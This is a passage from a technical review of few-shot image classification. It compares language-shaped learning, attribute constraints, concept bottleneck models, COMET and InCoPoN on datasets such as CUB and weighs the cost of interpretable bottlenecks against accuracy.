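The margins of error are about one point either way. L3 and language-shaped learning are therefore tied on ShapeWorld, where generating a sentence adds no measurable accuracy once the embedding has learned from language. This also held when Mu and colleagues trained the image networks from scratch. On Birds, L3 did worse than a model that had never seen a description, and 7.3 points worse than language-shaped learning. Language-shaped learning was also up to 50 times faster at test time because it doesn't generate sentences.

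Language-shaped learning gains 3.3 points on Birds, much less than COMET's 10.8, but it does not need part locations in the test photographs.

### How much language, and does it have to be correct?

Mu and colleagues deliberately limited the bird descriptions, pooling CUB's sentences for each species and keeping between one and 60. The results in the table use 20 per species, or 2,000 for the 100 training species. Language-shaped learning gained little from more than 20 per species. L3 needed far more sentences even to get close to the model without language.

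This shows that very little text is enough to shape an embedding, which matters to anyone paying for annotations. It is weaker evidence against bottlenecks in general, because even 60 sentences are a fraction of the several hundred that CUB has for most species. L3 was still improving as it got more sentences, and the test does not show how well it would have done with all of them.

In another test, Mu and colleagues shuffled the captions across tasks, so that the model learned to predict descriptions of the wrong things. Accuracy fell on ShapeWorld, so the content of the captions clearly matters there. On Birds, the model did no worse than one without language, and they conclude that language is less important for birds.

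Captions reduced to their colour words did not provide the full benefit on either dataset, and neither did captions with the colour words removed. Scrambling each caption's words hurt performance on Birds but hardly mattered on ShapeWorld. This is surprising, since every ShapeWorld rule is about how two objects are positioned. Probably the shape names were enough of a hint, and the model could work out the arrangement from the pictures.

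### Attributes as a soft constraint

Tokmakov, Wang and Hebert (2018), in *Learning Compositional Representations for Few-Shot Recognition*, applied the same idea to attributes. Each attribute d gets an embedding a_d of its own, and training pushes the image embedding f(x) to reflect the attributes of its species. They tried a hard and a soft version. The hard constraint requires the image embedding to equal the sum of its attribute embeddings:

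$$f(x) = \sum_{d \in D(x)} a_d$$

where D(x) is the set of attributes of the species in the photograph. This leaves no room for anything outside the attribute list. The soft constraint minimises

$$\sum_{d \notin D(x)} f(x)\cdot a_d \;-\; \sum_{d \in D(x)} f(x)\cdot a_d$$

so the embedding has to agree with the attributes that are present and disagree with the others, but can also hold other information. In practice this means training one yes-or-no classifier per attribute on the shared features. An extra term keeps the attribute embeddings at right angles to each other, which helps when two attributes usually occur together, such as natural scenery and vegetation. New classes need no attribute labels. The model simply fits a classifier to the frozen features.

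Tokmakov and colleagues used 130 attributes for CUB and 89 for SUN397, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. The model had to choose among 100 new species in CUB or 200 new kinds of scene in SUN397, so these figures are not comparable with 5-way accuracy.

| Training | CUB, 1-shot | CUB, 5-shot | SUN397, 1-shot | SUN397, 5-shot |
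|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attributes | 46.1 | 68.9 | 35.4 | 56.4 |
| With the soft constraint | 52.5 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 65.9 |

On the classes used for training, the corresponding gains were only 2.5 points for CUB and 1 point for SUN397, so the attributes helped mainly with new classes.

The hard constraint raised accuracy slightly on CUB and lowered it on SUN397, where the attribute list was less complete. Since both versions use the same attributes, this is good evidence that forcing everything through an incomplete list can lower accuracy.

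The supervision doesn't take much labelling work either. A quarter of the CUB attributes gave almost the full benefit. Because the labels apply to whole categories, one person labelled 386 ImageNet categories in three days.

However, the gain depends a lot on the rest of the model. With a prototypical network in place of the fitted classifier, the constraint lowered one-shot accuracy on CUB from 43.2% to 41.5% and raised five-shot accuracy only from 67.8% to 68.4%. The gain also shrank as networks got deeper. One-shot accuracy on SUN397 rose by 8.0 points with ten layers, 3.5 with 18 and 2.5 with 34. Tokmakov and colleagues found that the deeper networks could learn to predict the attributes without changing their features much. Applying the constraint to intermediate layers as well increased the gains to 6.2 points with 18 layers and 4.6 with 34.

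### Parts, tumours and class descriptions in 2026

The newest few-shot results with parts are small. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, had annotators outline the parts of objects in 100 photographs for nearly every one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and reused existing outlines for the rest. The annotation took about 8,000 hours. They then added the parts to two few-shot learners and measured 5-way accuracy:

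| Method | Shots | Without parts | With parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEMD | 1 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| DeepEMD | 5 | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Meta-Baseline | 1 | 73.8 | 74.7 |
| Meta-Baseline | 5 | 90.6 | 91.3 |

DeepEMD matched the annotated parts instead of randomly chosen regions. For Meta-Baseline, which compares embeddings of whole images, Li and colleagues added three branches that process the three largest parts. Both models still use the parts at test time, so neither experiment tests supervision used only in training. The gains of 0.7 to 1.2 points are reported without margins of error. The extra branches also make Meta-Baseline larger, which might account for some of its improvement.

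Li and colleagues compared using parts only during training with using them as a bottleneck, on ordinary ImageNet classification. Their recognition model has layers that predict part outlines during training and are dropped afterwards. It reached 67.8% accuracy on unaltered images, against 67.3% for a two-stage model that classifies from its predicted parts and 67.1% for a network without parts. The half-point advantage over the two-stage model is small, but that model needed 60.9 million parameters at test time, compared with 25.6 million for the recognition model. Auxiliary supervision can also reduce accuracy, which fell to 65.5% when the training data included only the hand-drawn outlines and no machine-made outlines for the remaining images.

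Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *ConceptM3oE*, where they classified children's brain tumours from 199 microscope slides. Their concepts include cell density, dead tissue and several biomarkers. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each tumour type and then averages those scores. Models that passed only scalar concept scores to the classifier scored 36.8% and 41.5%. The same designs scored about 75% with richer concept embeddings and a path that lets other information through. A comparable model without concepts scored 79.9%.

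The richer model outperformed the model without concepts only when there was less training data. With 50 training slides, it scored 66.7% against 56.4%. These figures are noisy. The score of the model without concepts had a standard deviation of 22 points across splits, and that model did worse with 150 slides than with 100. The collapse of the scalar bottleneck may be due more to badly predicted concepts than to the bottleneck itself. Even in the richer model, some pathways predicted several concepts no better than chance.

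Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, use descriptions only during training. They embed one description per class with a frozen language model, then train the image network so that the similarities between its classes match those between the descriptions. They test ordinary classification with no new classes, and even their smallest training set, 2% of CIFAR-10, has 100 photographs per class. With that 2%, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.9%. It rose from 79.6% to 84.8% with 20% of the data, and from 94.8% to 95.1% with all of it. Descriptions therefore helped more with limited data than with the full set, but the gain was smaller at 2% than at 20%.

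Gowda and colleagues also repeated the shuffling test. On CIFAR-10, mismatched descriptions lowered accuracy to 93.1%, below the model without language. On a set of faces in which hair colour was a misleading clue to gender, accuracy was 61.3% without descriptions, 68.9% with mismatched ones and 72.1% with correct ones. They attribute their gains to the meaning of the descriptions, but most of the gain on the faces remained when the descriptions were mismatched. This may be because the faces fall into only two classes, and swapping two descriptions does not change how similar they are to each other, so the training target would stay the same.

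### The reply from defenders of the bottleneck

Defenders of bottlenecks reply that a model which drops its concepts at test time can't explain its decisions in terms of them. Language-shaped learning produces an ordinary prototypical network with unnamed coordinates. One could keep the decoder to describe each class, but the classifier never uses the description. If the decoder calls a brown beak black, a birdwatcher can correct the word, but the classification will stay the same. In L3, the classifier uses the description, so correcting it can change the decision. Intervening to replace the generated sentence with the true one raised accuracy on ShapeWorld from 70% to 78%.

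Some evidence suggests that training with concepts can have a lasting effect on a model even when its decisions don't depend on them. Tokmakov and colleagues used a tool that checks which units in a network respond to recognisable things. In the last layer of their scene network, the soft constraint raised the number of such units from 169 to 333 out of 512, and the number of distinct concepts from 92 to 119. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents in simulated rooms to pick the odd object out. During training, the right object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these properties. In tests where each property singled out a different object, these agents chose by the explained property more than 85%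 of the time. They needed no explanations at test time, and predicting explanations worked better than receiving them as input.

So training with concepts can control what a model focuses on. But this is evidence about the model's general behavior, and it doesn't tell a user why the model called this particular bird a raven. The deeper networks also learned the attributes without much change to their features, so accurate attribute predictions don't guarantee that the classifier relies on the same evidence.

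The other reply concerns the Birds result, where L3 had to write its own descriptions after learning from 20 sentences per species, and some of what it wrote was wrong or barely English. A bottleneck can avoid this by choosing from existing phrases. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) starts from a pretrained vision-language model and uses the labelled images to pick a list of attributes for each class. With one image per class it reached 60.1%, against 57.2% for CoOp, which tunes a prompt made of unnamed numbers. CoOp overtook it at eight images per class, which fits the idea that a fixed list helps most when examples are scarce. *UniFGVC* (2025) instead has a large multimodal language model write the descriptions, and uses them to classify without further training.

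With more data, a bottleneck can also reduce accuracy only slightly. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts and, on most of six datasets, matches the accuracy of the unrestricted model it learns from. To some extent, concepts can both guide training and carry the decision. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding a concept loss raised accuracy compared with training on the task alone, even though the bottleneck stayed in place.

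These results weaken the claim that a verbal bottleneck must lose accuracy. They don't overturn Mu and colleagues' comparison, because CoOp is not a language-shaped learner. A fair test would compare a verbal bottleneck with a language-shaped learner, using the same pretrained network and descriptions for both, and only the language-shaped learner would stop using the descriptions at test time.

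## The view that an interpretable bottleneck is worth some accuracy

Zarei and Komeili, who had earlier built a concept-based learner called InCoPoN, think a model should do few-shot tasks along dimensions people understand whenever it can. Their reason is that a model that has seen one photograph of each species makes more mistakes than an ordinary classifier, so its users have more need to check its reasons. They expect a bottleneck only to come close to the accuracy of unstructured learners. They also want the model to detect when the named attributes are not good enough for a task, and to compensate.

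### How the attribute model works

For each task, the model goes through these steps:

1. As outlined earlier, the model predicts the named attributes of every photograph and averages them into a prototype for each new species. The attribute predictor stays fixed after its own training.
2. A selector network reads the prototypes of all the species in the task and chooses which attributes to use.
3. Another network reads the prototypes and decides whether to add a set of unnamed attributes, which the model has learned purely for accuracy.
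4. The model assigns the query to the nearest prototype, using only the chosen attributes.

Any one bird lacks most of the 312 attributes in CUB, so a model trained in the ordinary way to predict them predicted "absent" for almost all of them. Zarei and Komeili fixed this by giving each photograph's present and absent attributes equal total weight in the loss. If a bird has 30 of the attributes, each counts for 1/30, and each of the 282 absent ones counts for 1/282.

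The selector's choice is a list s of ones and zeros. With â(x) for the predicted attributes of a query and c_k for the prototype of species k, the classification rule (before any unnamed attributes) is

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(s \circ \hat a(x),\; s \circ c_k)}}{\sum_{k'} e^{-d(s \circ \hat a(x),\; s \circ c_{k'})}}$$

Here is a made-up 1-shot example with two species, three attributes and squared distance:

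| Attribute | Query | Raven prototype | Crow prototype | Squared difference, raven | Squared difference, crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick beak | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Black wings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Black legs | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 0.37 | 0.25 |

With all three attributes, the query is closer to the crow. Suppose it is really a raven, and the only support photograph of a raven doesn't show the legs. A selector that has learned over many practice tasks to treat leg colour as unreliable would drop that attribute, and the query would then be closer to the raven, at a distance of 0.01 compared with 0.25 for the crow. Dropping "black wings" as well would shorten the explanation without changing the answer.

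Choices of exactly 0 or 1 give no useful gradient for training, because a small change in the selector's weights usually leaves them unchanged. During training, the selector therefore produces noisy values between 0 and 1, which move closer to 0 or 1 as training goes on. At test time, it keeps every attribute it gives a probability above one half. An optional penalty with weight η makes it keep fewer attributes.

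### The cost on four datasets

Zarei and Komeili compared their model, without the unnamed attributes, with four unstructured learners on the same four-layer backbone. Besides CUB, they used aPY (everyday objects and animals), SUN (scenes) and AWA (animals). The table gives 5-way accuracy in per cent, with margins of error of up to one point either way:

| Method | CUB, 1-shot | CUB, 5-shot | aPY, 1-shot | aPY, 5-shot | SUN, 1-shot | SUN, 5-shot | AWA, 1-shot | AWA, 5-shot |
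|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching network | 60.3 | 74.2 | 40.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 | 78.3 | 45.1 | 59.9 |
| MAML | 55.6 | 66.4 | 40.7 | 49.4 | 60.6 | 70.3 | 35.1 | 46.9 |
| Relation network | 60.3 | 72.1 | 38.1 | 52.3 | 62.9 | 77.7 | 44.6 | 56.1 |
| Prototypical network | 53.8 | 71.4 | 41.9 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 78.6 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Attribute model | 56.3 | 71.4 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 42.6 | 56.1 |

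At one shot, the attribute model is 4.0 points behind the best competitor on CUB, 1.3 on aPY, 2.3 on SUN and 2.5 on AWA. At five shots, the gaps are between 2.1 and 3.8 points. Zarei and Komeili describe their results as on par with the unstructured learners, which is slightly generous because the model is consistently a little worse than the best of them.

The prototypical network is the most informative comparison, because it classifies by the same rule along unnamed dimensions. The attribute model beats it by 2.5 points on CUB at one shot, ties with it at five shots, and loses on every other dataset. Even the one-shot lead is doubtful, because Cao and colleagues reported 57.1% for a four-layer prototypical network on the same kind of task, and Mu and colleagues 58.0%, both above the attribute model's 56.3%. Training details and test species can differ between papers, so this doesn't prove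 that the baseline was too low, but concluding from CUB that the names raised accuracy would be unwise.

### Choosing attributes for each task

On CUB at one shot, the selector cut the average number of attributes from 312 to 97 and raised accuracy from 52.4% to 56.3%. It kept more attributes when it had more examples, about 171 at three shots and 219 at five. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which extra dimensions do the most harm when each prototype is based on a single example.

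A penalty with η = 0.001 reduced the number of attributes used at one shot to 44, and accuracy was still 55.0%, better than with all 312. On the other three datasets, the selector dropped about half of the attributes at one shot. Accuracy there rose by only 0.6 to 1.0 points, which is within the margins of error, so the selector's main benefit on those datasets is a shorter explanation.

More recent work with plentiful data also suggests that short lists of concepts can be enough. On three of its datasets, *AnyBottle* needed 27 or fewer to reach 90% of the accuracy it had with its full set.

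A short list is useful only if it is correct, and here the attribute model is weaker than its headline figures suggest. On new CUB species, the predictor gets 78.8% of the present attributes and 76.7% of the absent ones right. For a bird with 30 of the 312 attributes, it will find about 24 but also report about 66 that the bird doesn't have, so nearly three quarters of the attributes it reports will be wrong. The classifier can tolerate this when the predictor makes the same mistake on every bird in the task, because the mistake cancels out of the distances, but a person reading the list still sees the wrong attributes.

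A bottleneck can be accurate even when most of the attributes in its explanations are wrong. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) trained several bottlenecks on the full CUB training set and counted how many of the attributes each model used for a photograph were in that photograph's labels. Their most accurate model identified 83.2% of the birds, but only 15% of the attributes it used were correct. Another identified 77.5% of the birds, with 54% of its attributes correct. I would choose the second model, because an explanation that is mostly false has little value.

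### Adding unnamed attributes

CUB's attributes also leave out some of the information in a photograph. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the recorded attributes of each photograph instead of the photograph itself, and the best one identified the right species out of 200 only 37.5% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from labelling errors, because a single worker judged each photograph. Still, a model that used only those labels would often be unable to tell two species apart.

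Zarei and Komeili therefore train a second network, with as many outputs as there are named attributes, only to classify well. Without a further constraint, this network might relearn what the named attributes already express. If one of its outputs tracked black wings, a user who corrected the named score for black wings would leave the same mistake in the unnamed output.

To prevent this, they train the second network to keep the mutual information between the two sets low. Mutual information is zero if knowing one set reveals nothing about the other, and it grows as they overlap. Nobody can compute it exactly for hundreds of scores, so a third network T estimates it. With ā for the unnamed attributes and â for the named ones,

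$$I(\bar a;\hat a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{same photo}}\big[T(\bar a,\hat a)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{different photos}}\big[e^{T(\bar a,\hat a)}\big]$$

T learns to give high values to pairs that come from the same photograph and low values to mismatched pairs. If it can't distinguish them, the right-hand side is close to zero. Training adjusts T to raise this estimate and adjusts the network that produces the unnamed attributes to lower it. The estimate is only a lower bound, so a low value may also mean that T is too weak to detect the overlap. T is a small network, with two hidden layers of 50 units, and on CUB it has to compare 624 scores.

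The model can add the unnamed attributes in some tasks and leave them out of others. The table gives 5-way 1-shot accuracy in per cent, and the brackets give the share of tasks that the model decided by named attributes alone:

| Dataset | Named only | Unnamed in a few tasks | Unnamed in more tasks | Unnamed in every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 56.3 | 57.5 (84%) | 60.5 (50%) | 63.9 |
| AWA | 42.6 | 43.1 (89%) | 45.2 (48%) | 46.4 |
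| CUB, a tenth of the attributes | 48.1 | 52.0 (75%) | 58.6 (28%) | not reported |

On CUB, the model matches the best unstructured learners at 60.5% accuracy, while basing half of its decisions only on named attributes. Unnamed attributes help more when there are fewer named ones.

The model is also supposed to identify which tasks need unnamed attributes, but there is little sign of this in these figures. Using unnamed attributes in every CUB task adds 7.6 points, so using them in a randomly chosen half of the tasks should add about 3.8, for an accuracy of 60.1%. The model's selection gives 60.5%. In the 84% column, random selection and the model's selection both give 57.5%. On AWA, the model's selection beats random selection by 0.1 and 0.6 points. All of these differences are smaller than the margins of error. The trade-off between accuracy and named decisions is real, but selecting tasks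 at random might have given almost the same results.

### Simulated corrections

An ordinary bottleneck lets a user correct a concept score and rerun the prediction. This can fail in few-shot tasks, because the decision also depends on the scores that the model predicted for the support photographs. If the model wrongly gives the raven prototype 0.4 for "black wings", correcting a raven query's score from 0.4 to 1 moves the query away from the raven prototype.

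Zarei and Komeili propose a different kind of correction, in which the user picks the species whose support photographs most resemble the query in the attribute concerned. The model then sets the query's score for that attribute to the value in that species' prototype, even if that value is wrong.

No person took part in their test. They used the dataset's labels to decide which prototype the user would pick, and corrected 5% or 10% of the selected attributes:

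| Setting | No correction | 5% corrected | 10% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, named attributes | 56.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 |
| CUB, with unnamed attributes | 63.9 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| AWA, named attributes | 42.6 | 45.2 | 46.7 |
| AWA, with unnamed attributes | 46.4 | 47.8 | 48.9 |

The average gain is 2.8 points on CUB and 2.65 on AWA. Corrections help less when unnamed attributes are present, so keeping named and unnamed attributes separate does not fully preserve the user's influence.

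These gains are probably higher than a real user would achieve. The test corrected only the queries that the model had got wrong, so a correction could never spoil a right answer. A real user wouldn't know which answers were wrong. On AWA, the labels describe whole species, so every photograph of a zebra has the same attributes. The query's labels therefore always match those of the correct species, and each correction partly reveals the answer. CUB has labels for individual photographs, but Saralajew and colleagues found that some of them describe parts of the bird that are out of view. The labels agree with the majority label for the species on only about 82% of photograph–attribute pairs. Somebody looking at the bird would sometimes choose different labels from those used in the simulation.

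### Do unnamed attributes bring back the opacity?

If half of the decisions depend partly on numbers that nobody can interpret, it is fair to ask what the method has achieved. Zarei and Komeili reply that a heat map can still explain an unnamed attribute by showing the image regions it responds to. But they admit that such maps can mislead, since a bright patch over a bird's head doesn't reveal whether the model used the shape of the beak, its colour or the eye. They argue for named attributes because of this weakness, so they can't rely on heat maps to explain the unnamed ones.

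People can try to name concepts after a model has learned them, but the names are only approximate. *Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts* (2025) describes one learned concept as roughly "red feather". In a photograph where the red feathers are almost hidden, this concept does not appear, and a different concept picks up a bit of red on the tail.

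Separating the two sets of attributes does not answer the objection either. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, studied models with a side channel, meaning any path that carries information to the classifier while bypassing the concepts. They argue that separation does not guarantee interpretability, because the side channel can still determine the answer using information unrelated to the concepts. They also argue that separation is unnecessary, because a classifier that ignores its side channel is interpretable whatever the channel contains.

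One proposal is to measure reliance on the side channel directly, by replacing its output with a value that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy did poorly on this test, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. Penalizing this reliance reduced it, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In one linear model that judged whether a face was young, accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to attributes such as grey hair.

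*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler method. It randomly switches off the whole side channel during training so that the model learns to make predictions without it. The user can then also switch it off at test time.

The few-shot model has an advantage over most of these designs because its side channel is either on or off for a whole task, so a user can know which decisions rest only on named attributes. In the concept-guided tumour model of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the extra path feeds into every prediction. I therefore think the objection to the few-shot model holds only for decisions that use unnamed attributes. A cautious user could pass those cases to an expert, though this would be more attractive if the model were better at choosing when to use unnamed attributes.

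### The cost when labels are scarce

Recent measurements of how much accuracy a bottleneck loses differ, partly because the models receive different kinds of help. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, found no loss. With one image per class, their bottleneck averaged 56.5% accuracy across several datasets, against 51.5% for a linear classifier on the same pretrained features. With all the training data, the figures were 90.0% and 86.8%. But their model also received written descriptions of every class, which the linear classifier did not.

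In medicine, the main problem with scarce labels may be the concepts. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) trained bottlenecks to judge whether growths in breast and lung scans were malignant, with concept labels for at most 20% of patients. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For breast masses, a standard bottleneck scored 0.819 on the diagnosis, close to an unrestricted model. It scored only 0.585 on the concepts, so a doctor would have received a fairly good diagnosis with reasons little better than guesses.

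Ma and Gilhuijs then started the final classifier from known links between each finding and cancer, and used the typical frequency of each finding to guide training on unlabelled patients. For breast masses, the concept score rose from 0.585 to 0.716 and the diagnosis score from 0.819 to 0.825, so better explanations did not reduce diagnostic accuracy here. However, they calculated those links and frequencies from concept labels in the training data, so a hospital without such records might gain less. After training with labels for 10% of patients, they also simulated corrections by replacing every wrong concept with the true one. This raised the diagnostic AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for breast masses.

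Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, give the most detailed measurement of the accuracy lost to an interpretable bottleneck. They graded pain from 484 photographs of sheep's faces, only 24 of which showed severe pain. Because the same three pain levels appear in training and testing, this is a test with scarce data but not strictly a few-shot task.

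The first model combined the appearance of the eyes, ears and nose with written descriptions from a clinical pain scale. It produced convincing explanations, but deleting a description changed the model's score for its answer by only about 0.0001. Its replacement, a strict bottleneck, scores eight states, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and predicts pain from those scores alone.

Agreement with the true pain level was measured with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Always answering "no pain" would be right 69% of the time but have a κ of 0.

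| Model | κ | Pain accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.609 | 83.1% | none |
| Bottleneck | 0.524 | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| Bottleneck that keeps facial regions separate | 0.446 | 77.7% | 91.1% |
| Bottleneck trained without concept labels | 0.528 | 79.1% | 10.9% |

The bottleneck lowers κ by 0.085. This is about one standard deviation across the five test splits, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán don't claim that it is statistically significant. The loss also depends on how exact the explanation has to be. The standard bottleneck mixes information between facial regions, so its score for the eye partly reflects the ears and nose. Keeping the regions separate makes the concepts more accurate but nearly doubles the loss in κ.

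The model's concept accuracy of 80.1% is below the 86.9% expected from always guessing the most common state of each region. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán say that the model gives up some accuracy on common states to find the rare ones that indicate pain. It does recognise 59% of partly closed eyes and 53% of rotated ears, although these make up only 14% of eyes and 9% of ears. But their figures for each state point to a simpler reason for the low total, which is the model's poor accuracy on noses. It is right about only 26% of noses, while always guessing the most common state would be right about 89%. On eyes and ears together, the model is right about 91% of the time, compared with 86% for the same guessing method.

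The nose scores show how a bottleneck can mislead. The state that indicates the most severe pain occurs once in the dataset, yet the model reported it for six of the 11 noses in the first 12 test images. It also treated this state as evidence that the sheep was not in pain. It had apparently learned to associate the state's name with some visual cue common in healthy sheep. A farmer could at least see this mistake in the explanation, although the study did not test whether farmers would notice it.

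The last row of the table is the most awkward for defenders of the bottleneck. Removing the concept labels made the explanation less truthful, because the eight scores no longer matched the states they were named after, but it did not measurably reduce the model's accuracy in judging pain.

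## The view that the gain does not come from the names

In the sheep experiment, a model trained without concept labels produced eight meaningless scores but graded pain about as accurately as one trained with the labels. Sceptics suspect this is common. They accept that concept models can be more accurate, but doubt that the meaning of the concepts is the reason.

COMET differs from a prototypical network in more than its named parts. On birds, it receives the location of each visible part in every photograph, including the photographs it has to classify. It also adds up many small comparisons instead of relying on one, and it divides the input into pieces, which might help whatever the pieces are called. Much of the evidence on these points comes from tests by Cao and colleagues, who list combining many models as one of three reasons why COMET generalises well.

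### Part locations in the test photographs

In *Interpretable Concept-Based Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning*, which introduced InCoPoN, Zarei and Komeili (2022) raise the objection to needing part locations at test time. They accept part labels on the support photographs, because a few-shot learner gets labelled examples anyway, but they argue that needing them on the query photographs would rule out many real uses.

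InCoPoN has to find the parts in a query photograph by itself:

1. A four-layer network turns the photograph into a feature map, which is a grid of cells with a list of features in each. The 15 parts share the first three layers, and each part has a last layer of its own.
2. For each part, a small detector scores every cell for how likely it is to hold the centre of that part. The detector learns from the training species, with the marked centre as the positive example and the other cells as negative ones.
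3. The features in the highest-scoring cell become the embedding of the part.
4. The model compares each part with the part prototypes of each species, as COMET does, but gives more weight to parts that the detector was confident about.

With e⁽ʲ⁾ for the embedding of part j in the query and P_y⁽ʲ⁾ for the prototype of that part in species y, the distance to species y is

$$D_y(x) = \frac{\sum_j w^{(j)}\, d\big(e^{(j)}, P_y^{(j)}\big)}{\sum_j w^{(j)}}$$

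Zarei and Komeili describe the weight w⁽ʲ⁾ as the inverse of the detector's probability but also write that more probable parts have more influence, so the weight presumably rises with the probability. Using this weight instead of equal weights added 0.3 points at one shot and 1.4 at five.

They also gave COMET their own arrangement of shared and separate layers, while still supplying the part locations. The table gives 5-way accuracy on CUB in per cent:

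| Method | Part locations in the query | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | Not used | 57.1 | 76.1 |
| InCoPoN | Predicted | 57.9 | 78.6 |
| COMET | Supplied | 67.9 | 85.3 |
| COMET with InCoPoN's layers | Supplied | 71.9 | 87.3 |

When the model has to find the parts itself, its one-shot lead over the prototypical network falls from 10.8 points to 0.8, which is within the margin of error. The five-shot lead falls from 9.2 points to 2.5. The bottom row is the better comparison for InCoPoN because the layers are the same. There, the supplied locations add 14 points at one shot and almost nine at five.

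This is strong evidence that COMET's bird results depend on information the competing methods did not have. Fifteen clicks on a bird show where it is and which parts of it are visible, and so separate it from the branches behind it. A fair test would also give the prototypical network some of this information, for example by cropping each photograph to the bird, but neither paper reports such a test.

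However, the drop comes partly from mistakes by InCoPoN's detectors, so it doesn't show that named parts are useless without annotation. The detectors use a shallow network and small images of 84 by 84 pixels. If a detector picks the wing instead of the belly, the model compares a wing with a belly. Zarei and Komeili don't report how often this happens.

They offer a different explanation for the weak one-shot result. If a part is hidden in a species' only support photograph, the model has no prototype for that part and has to use an average over the whole feature map instead. This can't be the main reason, since COMET has the same hidden parts, also falls back on the whole photograph, and still reaches 67.9%.

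The objection doesn't apply to the cell and news article datasets, where the masks are fixed lists of genes or words. These lists add outside knowledge that the competing methods lack, but they require no extra work at test time. Something other than annotation must explain the gains on those two datasets.

### Combining many predictors

Another candidate is that COMET combines many predictors, which often helps even if they all look at the same thing. Suppose that three classifiers choose between two species, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

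$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

Voting has raised accuracy from 70% to 78% without any new information. The gain depends on how often the three classifiers fail on different photographs, since voting would add nothing if they always failed on the same ones.

Cao and colleagues tested this by training several prototypical networks separately on the whole input and letting them vote. They also tested a version of COMET in which all the concepts share one network, to see whether COMET benefits simply from having more weights. On birds, the concepts always share a network. The table gives one-shot accuracy:

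| Method | CUB | Tabula Muris | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 57.1 | 64.5 | 58.3 |
| Ensemble of prototypical networks | 64.0 | 67.2 | 62.4 |
| COMET, one shared network | 67.9 | 78.2 | 69.8 |
| COMET, a network per concept | not run | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Extra weights do not explain the gain. Sharing one network lowers COMET's score by only 1.2 points on cells and 1.7 on news, and on birds a single shared network outperforms an ensemble.

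Voting explains much of COMET's gain on birds, supplying 6.9 of the 10.8 points. The bird ensemble had only five members, because a larger one ran out of memory, while COMET had 15 parts and the whole photograph. A larger ensemble might have come closer to COMET, although each new member usually adds less than the one before. On the other two datasets, the ensembles had as many members as COMET had concepts (190 for cells and 126 for news), but voting supplied only 2.7 of the 14.9 points gained on cells and 4.1 of the 13.2 gained on news.

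The ensemble is not an exact control. It counts votes from members trained separately, whereas COMET adds up distances and trains all its concept learners on one joint loss, so they can learn to make up for each other's weaknesses. A closer control would train many whole-input networks together and add up their distances. With squared distances, that is the same as one prototypical network with a much longer embedding. This would have been easy to run, but Cao and colleagues don't report it.

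The Tabula Muris column is also a poor guide to what lifts a learner above a strong baseline, because Yao and colleagues later got 80.0% from a single well-run prototypical network, almost 13 points more than the 190-member ensemble. They partly blamed dropout noise for the earlier low score, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because a vote among 190 noisy networks should cancel much of the noise and the ensemble still reached only 67.2%. Their longer training may have mattered more. Comparisons between versions of COMET are safer, because any flaw in the procedure probably affected all of them.

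### Parts that nobody named

If the names matter, COMET should do clearly worse with parts that have none. Cao and colleagues tested this on birds, using landmarks that a network found without human guidance. The network learned to summarise each photograph as the positions of 30 points, from which it had to reconstruct the image. Nobody specified what the points should mark, and many landed on the background. Cao and colleagues drew a box around each point and used the box as a concept mask.

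With these masks, COMET made thirty comparisons at automatically chosen places and reached 64.8% accuracy at one shot and 82.0% at five. The five-member ensemble, whose members each vote on the whole photograph, did about as well, with 64.0% and 82.3%.

The landmark results are a problem for both sides. Landmarks need no labels in the query photograph, yet with them COMET kept 7.7 points of its 10.8-point lead over the prototypical network, so annotation can't explain the whole gain, even on birds. But InCoPoN, which looks for 15 named parts, scored 6.9 points lower than COMET with 30 unnamed landmarks, so the landmarks' usefulness did not depend on a person being able to name them.

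Cao and colleagues also used landmarks on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, for which they had no part labels. COMET scored 70.4% with one shot and 86.7% with five, compared with 67.2% and 82.9% for DeepEMD, the best competitor. The researchers did not test an ensemble on this dataset, so voting might again explain the lead.

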